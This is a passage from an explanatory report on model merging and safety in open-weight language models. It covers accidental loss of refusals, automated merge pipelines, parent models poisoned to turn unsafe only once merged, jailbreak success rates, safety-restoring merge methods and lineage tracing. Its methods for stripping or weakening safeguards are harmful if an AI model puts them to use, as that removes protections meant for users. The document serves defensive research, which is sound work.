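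The number of people is also a poor measure of how much harm each could do. Five people with a dangerous specialist aim could do more harm than the 900 who download a general-purpose model. But people who know enough to achieve such an aim are more likely to be able to fine-tune a model, or to know somebody who can.

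## What happens when the person merging intends no harm?

Merging adds little for people who want a harmful model, because cheap fine-tuning already gives them one. That argument doesn't apply to someone who wanted a safe model and made an unsafe one by accident. Without merging, they would probably have fine-tuned a model on harmless examples of the skill they wanted, or downloaded one that somebody else had fine-tuned, so merging should be compared with ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning. If the merged model is unsafe because somebody tampered with one of the models that went into it, the comparison should be with downloading a tampered model and using it without merging.

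### What an ordinary fine-tune costs

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model much less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports on aligned models that complied with none of a standard set of harmful requests. After training on 100 harmless examples, they complied with more than 52%, even when the examples were chosen to conflict as little as possible with the safety training. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of four models separately on school maths and on biomedical questions. The share of unsafe answers rose in all eight cases, by 6 to 23 percentage points.

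Published models look better on average. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public derivatives of two small aligned models with the originals. The eight Llama derivatives scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety, or 3.1 points lower without the one that was really the base model. The four Qwen derivatives scored slightly higher than the original. Individual results ranged from a loss of 14 points for one Llama fine-tune to a gain of 18 for a Qwen one. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so these averages may not hold for public fine-tunes in general.

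### AutoMerger, step by step

Accidents are most likely to go unnoticed in a merge pipeline, which is software that chooses parents, merges them and publishes the result with little or no human review. Maxime Labonne built one called AutoMerger. According to kosti, in *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, an early version drew two models at random from the top 20 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by benchmark scores. It then chose one of two merging methods at random. The code of a later version, on Hugging Face, repeats these steps:

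1. Download the leaderboard, keep the Llama models with 8 billion weights, and rank them by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.
2. Draw two models at random from the top 15.
3. Pick one of three merging methods at random, with fixed settings.
4. Merge the two models with mergekit.
5. Write a page that names the parents and gives the recipe, and publish the merge.
6. Rent a graphics processor and test the merge's abilities.
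7. Wait three hours and start again.

The pipeline published each merge before testing it, and the code has no step for withdrawing one that did badly. The tests covered reasoning, exam questions, common sense and truthfulness. The truthfulness test uses questions such as why chameleons change colour, so it doesn't measure refusals. Hugging Face's *AutoMerger* page also lists an old complaint that the automatically generated merges were all empty, a fault anyone reviewing the files would have caught.

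A model can lose its refusals without falling in such a ranking. When Ma and colleagues removed an estimated safety direction from Qwen, its general knowledge score fell by only about one point. An uncensored copy of a good model could therefore rank almost as high as the original, and AutoMerger's code excluded a few models by name but did not filter out uncensored ones. Each of the 15 models had a 2-in-15 chance of being a parent in any given merge. At the maximum of eight merges a day, a single faulty model among them would have gone into about one new merge daily.

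Some of the parents were already merges. In kosti's data on 110 AutoMerger models, the most common base model, used 14 times, was StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp, whose name indicates that it is itself a merge. A fault can survive several rounds of this. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the shares of a faulty ancestor's task vector in two parents, a merge that interpolates between them has the share

$$s_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,s_A + \alpha\,s_B$$

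Averaging a fully faulty model with a clean one halves the fault's share to 0.5, and further rounds with clean partners reduce it to 0.25 and then 0.125. But if both parents have a share of 0.5, their average does too. This may happen often when parents come from the top of one leaderboard. Three of the five most common base models in kosti's data have "experiment24" or "experiment26" in their names, so they may be closely related.

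A merged model's behaviour may not exactly match each parent's share of its weights, but in Ma and colleagues' merges, compliance rose steadily as the uncensored parent's share increased. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes how vulnerabilities also spread through ordinary fine-tuning, from a parent to the models fine-tuned from it but not from those models back to the parent. A merge can inherit vulnerabilities from several parents at once.

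### What runs in 2026

AutoMerger is now paused, though its Hugging Face profile lists one of its merges with about 4,070 downloads. Nobody seems to have counted the merging pipelines that still run, but the means of building one are easier to find than they were.

One other pipeline, PocketFactory, has published a merge of the aligned Qwen2.5 1.5B with its base model, in three compressed sizes for home computers. Hugging Face's *AutoMerge-6e703cda* page lists no date, merge proportions or test results. Similar merges of a larger Qwen in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* scored no better than the base model on ToxiGen. PocketFactory's merge may also do no better than its base, and people who download it can't tell from the page.

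Newer tools search for good merging recipes instead of drawing them at random. Evolutionary merging tries many combinations of strengths, scores the resulting models, keeps the best and varies them again. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues) provides a free library for this. *EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random variation with a model that learns to propose better strengths. If the score measures only skill, the search can weaken the merged model's refusals, as happened in Hammoud and colleagues' automatically tuned merges.

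AI agents can now follow packaged instructions for merging too. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *model-merging* (2026) audits one such package, which includes examples of uploading models to public sites. The package passed because it had no malicious code, but the audit did not cover the safety of models an agent might make with it.

### What the skill-merging benchmark found

The best evidence on accidents comes from Ma and colleagues' August 2026 benchmark. The table shows the share of its 400 harmful requests that models merged with a harmless maths specialist complied with. Results are given for three merging strengths, averaged over the four merging methods.

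| Aligned model | Before merging | Maths at 0.2 | Maths at 0.6 | Maths at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.5% | 16.9% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3% | 51.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% |

The apparent improvement in Qwen and Llama comes mostly from an error in scoring requests for copyrighted text, so the safest reading is that they got no worse. Mistral got clearly worse, by about 16 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that only strongly aligned models tolerate a harmless merge.

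Two other results complicate this. They added a model fine-tuned on general instruction-following data to Qwen2.5 7B, and compliance rose from 20% to 28%. They also tried the maths merge on three more models. Compliance stayed at 2% for Gemma 2 9B and rose only from 12% to 14% for Phi-4-mini, but it rose from 8% to 14% for Qwen2.5 14B. That is about 24 more of the 400 requests, which is hard to dismiss as noise. Strong alignment seems to help, but a developer can't rely on it, because Qwen2.5 14B also started with low compliance.

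The full-strength figures also allow a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, although Ma and colleagues did not present them that way. With plain task arithmetic, the full-strength "merge" is the fine-tuned maths model itself. For Mistral, this model complied with 65.2% of requests, and weaker merges made by the same method complied with 51.5% to 65.5%. Merging therefore did essentially no damage beyond what the fine-tuning had already done, and low-strength merges did less.

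Ma and colleagues also attacked the models with an automated search for text that gets past refusals. On a sample of 50 requests, this raised the unmerged Qwen2.5 7B's compliance from 24% to 48%, while the maths merges reached 28% to 38%. With well-known jailbreaks, compliance was 76% for the unmerged Qwen model, 66% to 76% for the Qwen maths merges, and 22% to 24% for the Llama ones. As with Gemma, Qwen's weakness was there before the merge, and plain requests did not reveal it.

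Each of these merges added only one specialist model, but people often combine several. The little evidence on merges of several specialists is mixed. The merged models in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* still refused plain harmful requests, but some of those made by Hammoud and colleagues were much less safe than any of the models they were made from.

### Poisoned parents

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* found that people can prepare models that are safe individually but become unsafe when merged. This can harm someone who merges them with good intentions and may even have tested each model first.

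People who never merge anything face a similar danger. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists malicious model files and adapters among the risks of public model sites, and points out that models are large, opaque and hard to inspect. Merging increases the exposure because it uses more models. If a proportion $p$ of published models is poisoned, and a merge draws on $k$ independent ones, the chance that at least one is poisoned is

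$$1-(1-p)^k \approx kp \quad \text{for small } p$$

At a made-up rate of one poisoned model in a thousand, a single download has a 0.1% chance of being poisoned, and a merge with eight ancestors has about a 0.8% chance of including a poisoned one. The second figure overstates the danger to the extent that merging dilutes whatever the poisoned parent contained. Merging also creates a testing problem that a simple download doesn't, because someone who tests only the parents hasn't tested the model they will use.

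### What the remedies cost

Testing the finished merge is the most direct remedy and covers accidents and poisoning alike. Putting 400 plain requests to a model took Ma and colleagues minutes on one graphics processor. At a compliance rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error on such a test is about four points:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{400}} \approx 0.04$$

This is enough to notice a loss like Mistral's, but a change of two or three points could go unnoticed. The automated attack was much slower, taking about three and a half minutes per request, or three hours for 50. AutoMerger already rented a processor to test each merge's abilities, so a plain refusal test would have added little to its costs, but an attack test would have taken as long as the pipeline's pause between merges.

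Developers can also build safety into the merge. Djuhera and colleagues' method, SafeMERGE, examines a fine-tuned model one layer at a time. It measures how closely the change from fine-tuning follows the direction in which alignment originally moved that layer's weights. If the match falls below a threshold, the method mixes that layer's change with the corresponding change from a separate model trained for safety:

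$$\Delta W_{\text{merge}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

The other layers stay as they were. The table gives the results for the models that Djuhera and colleagues had fine-tuned on maths.

| Model | Unsafe answers, original | After fine-tuning | After SafeMERGE | Maths accuracy, fine-tuned | Maths accuracy, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
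| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 78.4% |

Three of the four repaired models gave fewer unsafe answers than the originals, with almost no loss of skill. The merging step runs on an ordinary processor. A developer also has to train the safe model, which took at most 2,500 public examples, but can reuse it for other tasks. Djuhera and colleagues picked the version of the safe model with the lowest harmfulness, so someone with less time to compare versions might get a weaker result.

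These experiments repaired fine-tuned models, not merges of several specialists. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, tested the harder case. They combined an aligned model, a safety-trained one and one or more specialists, and compared several methods with their own, AlignMerge. It looks for weights that minimise

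$$L = L_{\text{geo}} + \lambda_{\text{align}}L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_{\text{bud}}L_{\text{bud}}$$

The first term in AlignMerge's loss keeps the merged model close to its parents. The second penalises changes in directions that strongly affect safe behaviour, and the third applies if an alignment score drops below a chosen minimum. Merged Llama 3 8B models gave toxic output 22.7% of the time with plain averaging, 11.8% with SafeMERGE and 8.3% with AlignMerge, compared with 18.4% for the aligned parent. AlignMerge matched plain averaging on instruction-following, and SafeMERGE scored about one point lower. The toxicity ranking was the same on average across four other model families. The drop in toxicity is large, but toxicity is not the same as compliance with harmful requests. AlignMerge also needs safety examples and a safety-trained parent, which a hobbyist merging two downloaded models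 may not have.

Safety-aware merging can also fail to repair accidental loss of safety, the kind that matters most here. Against an uncensored parent, a version of SafeMERGE worked about as well as Ma and colleagues' defence, cutting compliance from 46% to 17%. But Ma and colleagues' defence didn't help the Qwen merge with the harmless instruction-following model, which complied with 28% of requests before the repair and 29% after. Both methods only delete parts of a parent's task vector, and accidental loss apparently doesn't lie along the direction they delete. Djuhera and colleagues' original SafeMERGE probably succeeded with harmless fine-tunes because it also adds safety back from another model.

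Han and Takahashi's patch also restores safety. They calculated a safety direction from the aligned model and strengthened it in each derivative, which raised the Llama derivatives' safety scores by about 8.5 points, more than they had lost. Calculating the direction took one or two minutes on a single processor for models of this size. The patch had little effect on the Llama derivatives' other scores, but with Qwen the safety gains came with a greater loss of ability or more refusals of harmless requests. They did not study merges specifically, so a developer would still have to test a patched merge.

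Vetting the parent models is the weakest of the three remedies on its own. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage, so a person often can't check whether a parent has an uncensored ancestor. The survey of vulnerabilities recommends digital signatures and file hashes, which prove that a file is the one its publisher released but would not reveal that the publisher's own fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. Testing each parent with a few hundred harmful requests would reveal this and takes a few minutes of computing. Ma and colleagues consider this test more sensitive than screening the weights, but it would still miss parents deliberately built to seem safe until somebody merges them.

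### How much risk these accidents add

The largest risk that merging directly adds is probably the accidental loss of refusals, mostly because merging is of little use to people who want a harmful model. Ma and colleagues put the number of merges on public sites in the tens of thousands, while 10a Labs found only 547 uncensored ones. Most merges therefore come from people who wanted something other than an uncensored model, and few of them have an obvious reason to test whether the merged model still refuses harmful requests.

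Merging still adds less risk than it first appears to, because much of the safety lost in a merged model was already lost in the ordinary fine-tuning of its parents, and users of those parents would face the same loss without any merging. The risk from merging itself comes mainly from automated searches that score candidate merges only on skill, untested combinations of several parents, and parents deliberately made to fail when merged. Nobody has measured how often these occur outside experiments.

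Losing safeguards by accident also harms different people than removing them deliberately. It puts at risk people who use a merged model in a product and assume it has its parent models' safeguards, such as a teenager talking to a companion app or a customer asking a company's chatbot about self-harm. The developer could have caught many of these failures with a refusal test lasting a few minutes, so this is one of the easier risks in open-weight models to reduce.

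## Is a harmful merge harder to trace than a harmful fine-tune?

Tracing a harmful model can mean finding the models that went into it (its parents), the person who made it, or the people responsible for the harm. If a repository's operators know the parents, they can look for other models built from them that have the same fault. If they know the maker, they can close that person's account. Merging does little to hide public parents from anyone who has the merged model's weights, and it hides the maker about as well as fine-tuning does. But it can make responsibility much harder to assign, especially when every parent looked harmless.

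### Missing records

Most models on Hugging Face have no documentation of which models they were made from. The site has a field where publishers can name the model they started from, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. Someone publishing a harmful model can leave the field blank or enter a false name, whether the model is a merge or a fine-tune.

Merges are easier to trace in one respect, because a few lines of text describe them completely. AutoMerger and the hosted merge service both published this recipe along with the model. Anyone with the recipe and the parent models can repeat the merge and check that the result matches the published model. To do the same for a fine-tune, they would also need the training data.

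Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, tried to use models' weights to fill in missing records of which model came from which. In a family of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights had a 0.99 correlation with the number of fine-tuning steps between them on the family tree. Extreme weights also became rarer during fine-tuning, which helps to show which of two related models came first. Their program combines these two measurements to build a family tree, but it gives every model except the base exactly one parent, so it can't correctly place a merged model, which has at least two.

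### Fingerprints that developers embed

A developer can also train a fingerprint into a model before releasing it, usually by teaching it to give a set answer to a secret kind of prompt. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it probably descends from the marked one. The developer can run this test without the suspect model's weights, even if the model is only available through a website. But a merge blends the marked model's weights with those of other models, so the fingerprint may weaken.

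Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DNF*, trained three models to give a fixed phrase whenever a prompt was in Shakespearean English with certain word choices. All three did so every time. Xu and colleagues then merged each one with a model of the same architecture that had not been trained to give the phrase, using task arithmetic and TIES, a method that resolves conflicts between task vectors before adding them. The table shows how often the secret prompts still produced the phrase after merging.

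| Marked model's share | Mistral, task arithmetic | Mistral, TIES | Llama 3, task arithmetic | Llama 3, TIES | Falcon 3, task arithmetic | Falcon 3, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| 50% | 97% | 99% | 87% | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| 40% | 66% | 94% | 1% | 90% | 77% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 59% | 0% | 78% | 18% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 100% |

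The fingerprint survived equal merges of two models well, but with task arithmetic it disappeared quickly as the fingerprinted model's share fell below half. In an equal merge of three models, each has only a third, so a fingerprint could fade without anyone intending it. Xu and colleagues tested only pairs, however.

Merging weakens a fingerprint only if the other parent lacks it. If a developer fingerprints a model and people later merge two of its descendants, both parents carry the fingerprint, and averaging two copies of the same change leaves it at full strength. Most merges combine models with a common ancestor, so a fingerprint in that ancestor should survive the merge about as well as it survived the fine-tuning of each parent.

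Fine-tuning weakens these fingerprints too. After Xu and colleagues trained their marked models on 5,000 ordinary examples, the secret prompts worked 62% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and the examples, which is somewhat less often than after an equal merge.

Xu, working with a largely different team, found that a different fingerprint held up better under merging. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained models on over 300 short texts about two invented families. To check a suspect model, they give it the first half of each text and measure how closely its continuation matches the real one, compared with its performance on texts outside the fingerprint. They merged a fingerprinted Llama 2 7B with a maths model using four methods, and the fingerprint scored close to 100% at every mixing proportion they tried.

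The two sets of scores use different scales. In the DNF experiments, unmarked models scored 0%. A KinGuard score of 50% means no detectable fingerprint, and an unmarked Llama 2 scored 55%. A KinGuard score near 100% is still strong evidence of a fingerprint, but that result comes from a single pair of models. KinGuard held up better under merging than under fine-tuning. Training the marked Llama 2 on one ordinary dataset lowered its score to 62%, not far above the unmarked model's 55%.

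An older fingerprint called IF, which links rare phrases to a fixed answer, survived merging well in the DNF experiments but was quickly erased in the KinGuard ones. The experiments used different models, which may explain the difference. Each team was also comparing IF with a fingerprint of its own. A developer therefore can't assume that a fingerprint will survive merging because it did so in one experiment, and failing to detect the fingerprint in a suspect model doesn't prove that the model wasn't made from the developer's.

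### Recovering a recipe from the weights

Someone who has a merge's weights can look for its parents even if nobody embedded a fingerprint. In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed one word in a prompt, such as "never" to "always", and measured how this shifted a model's attention, meaning which words it draws on as it processes the text. This worked well in their tests, where a public merge of three models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to each parent, even though they warn that a merge may mix its parents' characteristics and so be harder to attribute to all of them.

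*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same merge by measuring how much each layer changes the model's internal representation of a prompt. The merge's average similarity to its three parents was 0.81, compared with 0.25 between unrelated models in the paper's main experiment. The paper also found that Zhang and colleagues' method gave unrelated models an average score of 0.75, so a score of 0.95 is much weaker evidence that two models are related than it first appears.

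Even a reliable similarity score may not separate a merge's parents from their siblings. Models fine-tuned from one base are all alike, so a sibling that had no part in the merge could score almost as high as a real parent. *modelDNA*, a free tool that Muhammad Awais Bin Adil and Saad Aamir described in July 2026, deals with this by comparing the changes each model made to the base. It works in five steps:

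1. Read a small sample of the suspect's weights. A fixed rule selects the same positions in every model of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion weights, this means downloading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, and takes around two minutes.
2. Compare the sample with a database of 37 base models to find the suspect's family.
3. List the models that might be its parents, along with their shared base.
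4. Find the mixture of the candidates' samples that best reproduces the suspect's sample.
5. Check whether the mixture fits much better than the best single candidate does.

The fourth step works because most merging methods are linear, or nearly so: each weight in the merge is a weighted sum of the parents' weights in the same position. Taking a sample doesn't alter that arithmetic. If $x_0$ is the sample from the base, $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the samples from the parents, and $y$ is the sample from the merge, then

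$$y \approx \alpha_0 x_0 + \alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2 + \dots$$

with the same shares $\alpha$ as in the full models. The shares always add up to one. This is obvious for an average. For task arithmetic, it follows from collecting the terms that contain the base:

$$x_0 + \lambda_1(x_1 - x_0) + \lambda_2(x_2 - x_0) = (1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\,x_0 + \lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2$$

Suppose the base has two weights, (0, 0), and its two descendants are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). If the merge is (0.5, 0.3), it must contain 0.5 of A and 0.3 of B, and the base makes up the remaining 0.2. If the merge were (0.5, −0.3), the shares would be 0.5 for A, −0.3 for B and 0.8 for the base. A negative share means someone subtracted B's task vector.

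The sum of the shares matters because real base models don't have weights of zero. If we add 100 to every number in the first example, the base becomes (100, 100), A becomes (101, 100), B becomes (100, 101) and the merge becomes (100.5, 100.3). A mixture of about 0.6 of A and 0.4 of B, with none of the base, now fits perfectly, although it is wrong. Its unrounded shares add up to about 0.999, so requiring the shares to add up to exactly one rules it out and leaves only the true answer of 0.5 of A, 0.3 of B and 0.2 of the base.

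Real samples contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, but the candidates are so similar that, according to *modelDNA*, an unrestricted fit still produces noise. With the restriction, the base can be subtracted from both sides:

$$y - x_0 \approx \alpha_1(x_1 - x_0) + \alpha_2(x_2 - x_0) + \dots$$

The fit now compares task vectors instead of whole models. Task vectors from separate training runs are usually almost at right angles, like those of A and B, so each one's contribution is much easier to determine.

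The same calculation could reveal that someone removed safety training by subtracting a safety vector from a specialist. The shares should then be 1 for the specialist, −1 for the aligned model and 1 for the aligned model's unsafe counterpart. The tool can output negative shares, but none of its published tests involved subtraction.

### How well it works

Bin Adil and Aamir first tested whether the tool could identify the model that others came from. They used well-documented public models and eight possible bases, and the tool identified the right base for all 13 models they scored. None of 107 wrong pairings reached the 90% probability required to report a match. Most of the 13 were fine-tunes, however, so this result provides little evidence about whether the tool can find the several parents of a merge. The tool placed AlphaMonarch-7B, the one model with merges in its ancestry, in the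 right family but did not identify it as a merge.

They tested the tool's estimates of the mixtures on merges whose makers had published the recipes. For a merge of three models with shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, all within 0.011. In another merge, the mixture of two models varied from layer to layer. The tool's estimates correlated with the published values at 0.999 for the weights that control attention and 0.970 for the other main group of weights.

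The tool labeled the three-parent merge "ambiguous", even though its estimates of the parents' shares were accurate. Two of the parents had task vectors with a correlation of 0.987, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. The merging method had also discarded part of each task vector at random, so fitting a mixture of the parents removed only 22% of the error left by the best single parent. The threshold for labeling a model a merge is 30%, because adding an irrelevant sibling to the fit can remove about 25% by chance. A cautious threshold seems right for a tool that people might use to accuse someone.

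These results are promising, but they come from two independent researchers who tested a handful of models, and all the merges descend from Mistral 7B. The samples and code are public, so anyone can rerun the tests. The method also has limits that a larger test wouldn't remove.

The most serious limitation is that an investigator has to know which parents to try. When Bin Adil and Aamir left AlphaMonarch's immediate parent off the list of candidates, the tool assigned one of AlphaMonarch's grandparents a share of 0.44. The tool did not classify the model as a merge, but someone who looked only at the shares could have mistaken them for a merge recipe. If someone privately fine-tunes a harmful parent, merges it and never publishes that parent, nobody else can put it on the list.

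Fine-tuning a merge afterwards also makes its recipe harder to recover. An exact merge removes nearly all the error left by the best single parent, but one that is later fine-tuned removes only about 40%, which is not far above what an irrelevant sibling can achieve. The model family stays recognisable through much more training. Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with six models trained further from it, and found that the direct similarity of their weights stayed above 0.99 after as many as 1.8 billion tokens and fell to just over 0.5 only after 500 billion or more. Harmful fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that many tokens.

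Most uncensored models on Hugging Face are compressed copies, but compression is less of an obstacle to tracing. *modelDNA* can read the most common format for compressed models, and a heavily compressed Mistral 7B still had a similarity of 0.998 to the original. However, the tool can't decompose merges that add or remove layers.

A determined adversary can defeat any kind of fingerprint, including these. But most publishers of uncensored models openly label them as uncensored and have no obvious reason to hide where they came from.

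### What a fine-tune's weights show

A fine-tuned model's weights can usually reveal which model it started from. In *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026), two close descendants of Llama 2 7B scored above 0.99 on a measure of shared ancestry. A third, which had gone through much more training, scored 0.34, and seven independently trained models of the same design scored almost zero. In the paper's smaller experiments, a model trained from scratch to imitate another also scored almost zero, so the measure detects inherited weights rather than similar behaviour.

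The score doesn't show which of two related models came first. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a third model from the same family to work this out. In the example above, the directions from the base to A and to B are at right angles (a cosine similarity of 0), while the directions from A to the base and to B partly overlap (0.71). The model whose directions to the other two overlap less is more likely to be the parent. This rule was right in 95.3% of decisions on 176 models, judged against the publishers' own descriptions. When Li and colleagues merged pairs of siblings, the rule almost always identified the merge as a descendant of the base, but it could not show which siblings had been merged.

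None of these methods identifies who fine-tuned a model or what data they used. An investigator who traces a harmful fine-tune to Llama 3 8B learns only that it shares a starting point with thousands of other models. The harmful part is in the task vector, which may not match anything published.

An investigator can learn more from a merge of public models than from a fine-tune. If the merge's recipe includes an uncensored model and a medical model, the investigator has two named models, each with a publisher, a page and an upload date. The merge must be newer than both. If the parents share an unusual fault, the investigator can also search for other merges that contain those parents. If the harmful parent was never published, the investigator loses this advantage, but the merge is no harder to trace than the fine-tune that produced that parent.

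### Who made it

Weights don't show who made them, so tracing a harmful model to its maker depends on accounts, payment records and server logs. A merge can be slightly harder to trace than a fine-tune, because someone can merge a large model at home instead of renting a processor to fine-tune it.

Publishing a merge leaves similar traces to publishing a fine-tune. The uploader needs an account, which they can open under a false name, unless they use something like the shared upload account that one merge host provided. A recovered merge recipe could narrow the search if a repository kept records of who had downloaded all the parent models, but popular parents have too many downloads for this to help much. None of the lineage studies tested whether investigators find the maker of a merge less often than the maker of a fine-tune.

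### Who is responsible when every parent looked harmless

Responsibility is fairly clear if one parent is openly uncensored, because its publisher removed the safety training and the person who merged it probably knew. Responsibility is much less clear when each parent passed a refusal test and the merge fails one, as with some of Hammoud and colleagues' automatically tuned merges. The developer of the base, the publishers of the parents, the person who merged them and the operator of any merge pipeline all contributed, and each can blame the others.

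A recovered recipe doesn't settle this, because a parent's share of the weights is not its share of the blame. In Choudhary and colleagues' merge, for example, the larger task vector dominated the result. An investigator could learn more by rebuilding the merge without each parent in turn and testing every version for refusals. This is cheap, but it may not produce a clear answer either. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aligned model complies with 5% of harmful requests:

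| Merge | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Aligned model with parent A | 5% |
| Aligned model with parent B | 5% |
| Aligned model with both | 40% |

Removing either parent lowers compliance by 35 points, so each appears to cause the entire increase. Each publisher could truthfully say that its model was safe until someone merged it with the other.

Whoever published the merge is then the most natural person to hold responsible, because they chose the combination and could have tested it in a few minutes. That argument is weaker if someone planted a hidden fault in a parent model, since a plain refusal test may have missed it. It also needs adjusting for automated pipelines such as AutoMerger, where nobody chose the pairs of models but the operator did choose to publish the merges without a refusal test.

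Ordinary fine-tuning can divide responsibility too, because harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals without the trainer knowing. But a fine-tune usually involves only one starting model, one dataset and one person who combined them. A merge has more contributors, any of whom may have caused the failure or could have prevented it.

Lineage evidence might also implicate the wrong publisher if the fit can't separate two similar sibling models. Thakur and Khoury stress that a lineage score can't by itself prove ownership or wrongdoing, and recommend combining it with release records and human review. Even a strong match to a single parent may not settle a dispute. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in one of Huawei's models and one of Alibaba's, while unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the connection,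 and according to *modelDNA*, no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis during the public dispute.

Assigning responsibility is therefore the part of tracing that merging clearly makes harder, mostly when the harm is accidental. Someone who deliberately merges an uncensored model into another is about as blameworthy as someone who fine-tunes a model to be uncensored, and may leave more evidence of how they did it.

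## Would merging matter more if fine-tuning became harder?

Merging would matter more if harmful fine-tuning stopped being cheap, even if merging itself did not improve. If developers made harmful fine-tuning slow and expensive, or if companies that rent out processors turned away people who tried it, anyone still looking for a harmful model would use the cheapest remaining method, which might be merging.

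Suppose harmful fine-tuning of a new model costs either $1 or $10,000, depending on how well the model resists it, and merging costs $2 unless somebody finds a way to block it. These prices are invented. The table gives the lowest cost of making a harmful version in each case.

| | Merging works | Merging blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning costs $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Fine-tuning costs $10,000 | $2 | $10,000 |

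If merging costs $2 and fine-tuning costs $1, blocking merges doesn't change the lowest price of getting a harmful model. If fine-tuning costs $10,000, blocking merges raises that price from $2 to $10,000. A developer who makes fine-tuning that expensive but doesn't block merges raises the lowest price only from $1 to $2, because people can still merge.

The example assumes that direct editing no longer works and that a suitable parent exists. Most uncensored parents come from fine-tuning or direct editing, so a safeguard that made both expensive would also make these parents scarce. But one person with enough money would have to make an uncensored version only once, and most people would then download it. Merging would mainly help those who wanted to pass its lack of refusals on to specialist models. If a developer protects the aligned model but also publishes an unprotected base model,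 people can create a parent by fine-tuning the base to answer anything, then merge it with descendants of the aligned model.

New safeguards would not affect models already in circulation, so merging would matter more only for models clearly more capable than the uncensored ones people can already download. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models already take substantial compute and expertise to fine-tune and run, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Merging would remove the need to fine-tune these models, but people would still need the compute and expertise to run them.

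Checks by providers would favour merging more directly, because people can merge a large model at home without renting a processor.

### What tamper resistance tries to achieve

A safeguard is tamper-resistant to the extent that it survives deliberate changes to the model's weights. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make harmful changes too difficult to be worthwhile.

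Developers can pursue this aim before or after a model has learned its core knowledge. One way to do it before is to filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. In one of them, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science and does little to protect simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. It also limits only what the model remembers. In one experiment, a model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer.

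After pretraining, developers can train the model to withstand an attack. Some methods simulate the attacker by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples during its own training, then adjusting it so that such fine-tuning works less well. Models that do withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. Each method has also trained against only a narrow range of attacks, according to Casper and colleagues, and a safeguard that holds against some attacks can fail against others. These safeguards may well fail against merging. Fine-tuning takes many small steps, each in whatever direction reduces the error at that point, and a model might learn to make those steps unproductive, but a merge moves all the weights at once in a direction that somebody else's training has already found.

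### What testers try

Researchers test tamper resistance by attacking the model and measuring how much harmful behaviour or knowledge they can bring out, and with what resources. The results depend heavily on the attack's settings, and researchers don't agree on whether to measure resources in training steps, tokens, computation or effort. To make such tests comparable, *TamperBench* (2026) applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models and searches over the settings for each combination. The search makes a safeguard less likely to look strong only because the attacker chose poor settings.

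In an August 2026 review, Casper and colleagues found that research on tamper resistance had mostly tested fine-tuning. They list other changes that can weaken a model's safety, including merging, pruning (removing some weights), quantisation and distillation (training one model to imitate another). They write that nobody had yet studied these as attacks on models with tamper-resistant training. There still seems to be no published test of whether such training withstands merging.

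Developers report even less testing before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They also read the documentation of the ten most downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned some filtering or curation of data for safety, one (gpt-oss again) reported tampering tests, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Developers may have done work they didn't report, and the count leaves out models released in 2026, but it suggests that fine-tuning won't become hard soon.

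### Does a fine-tuning test already cover merging?

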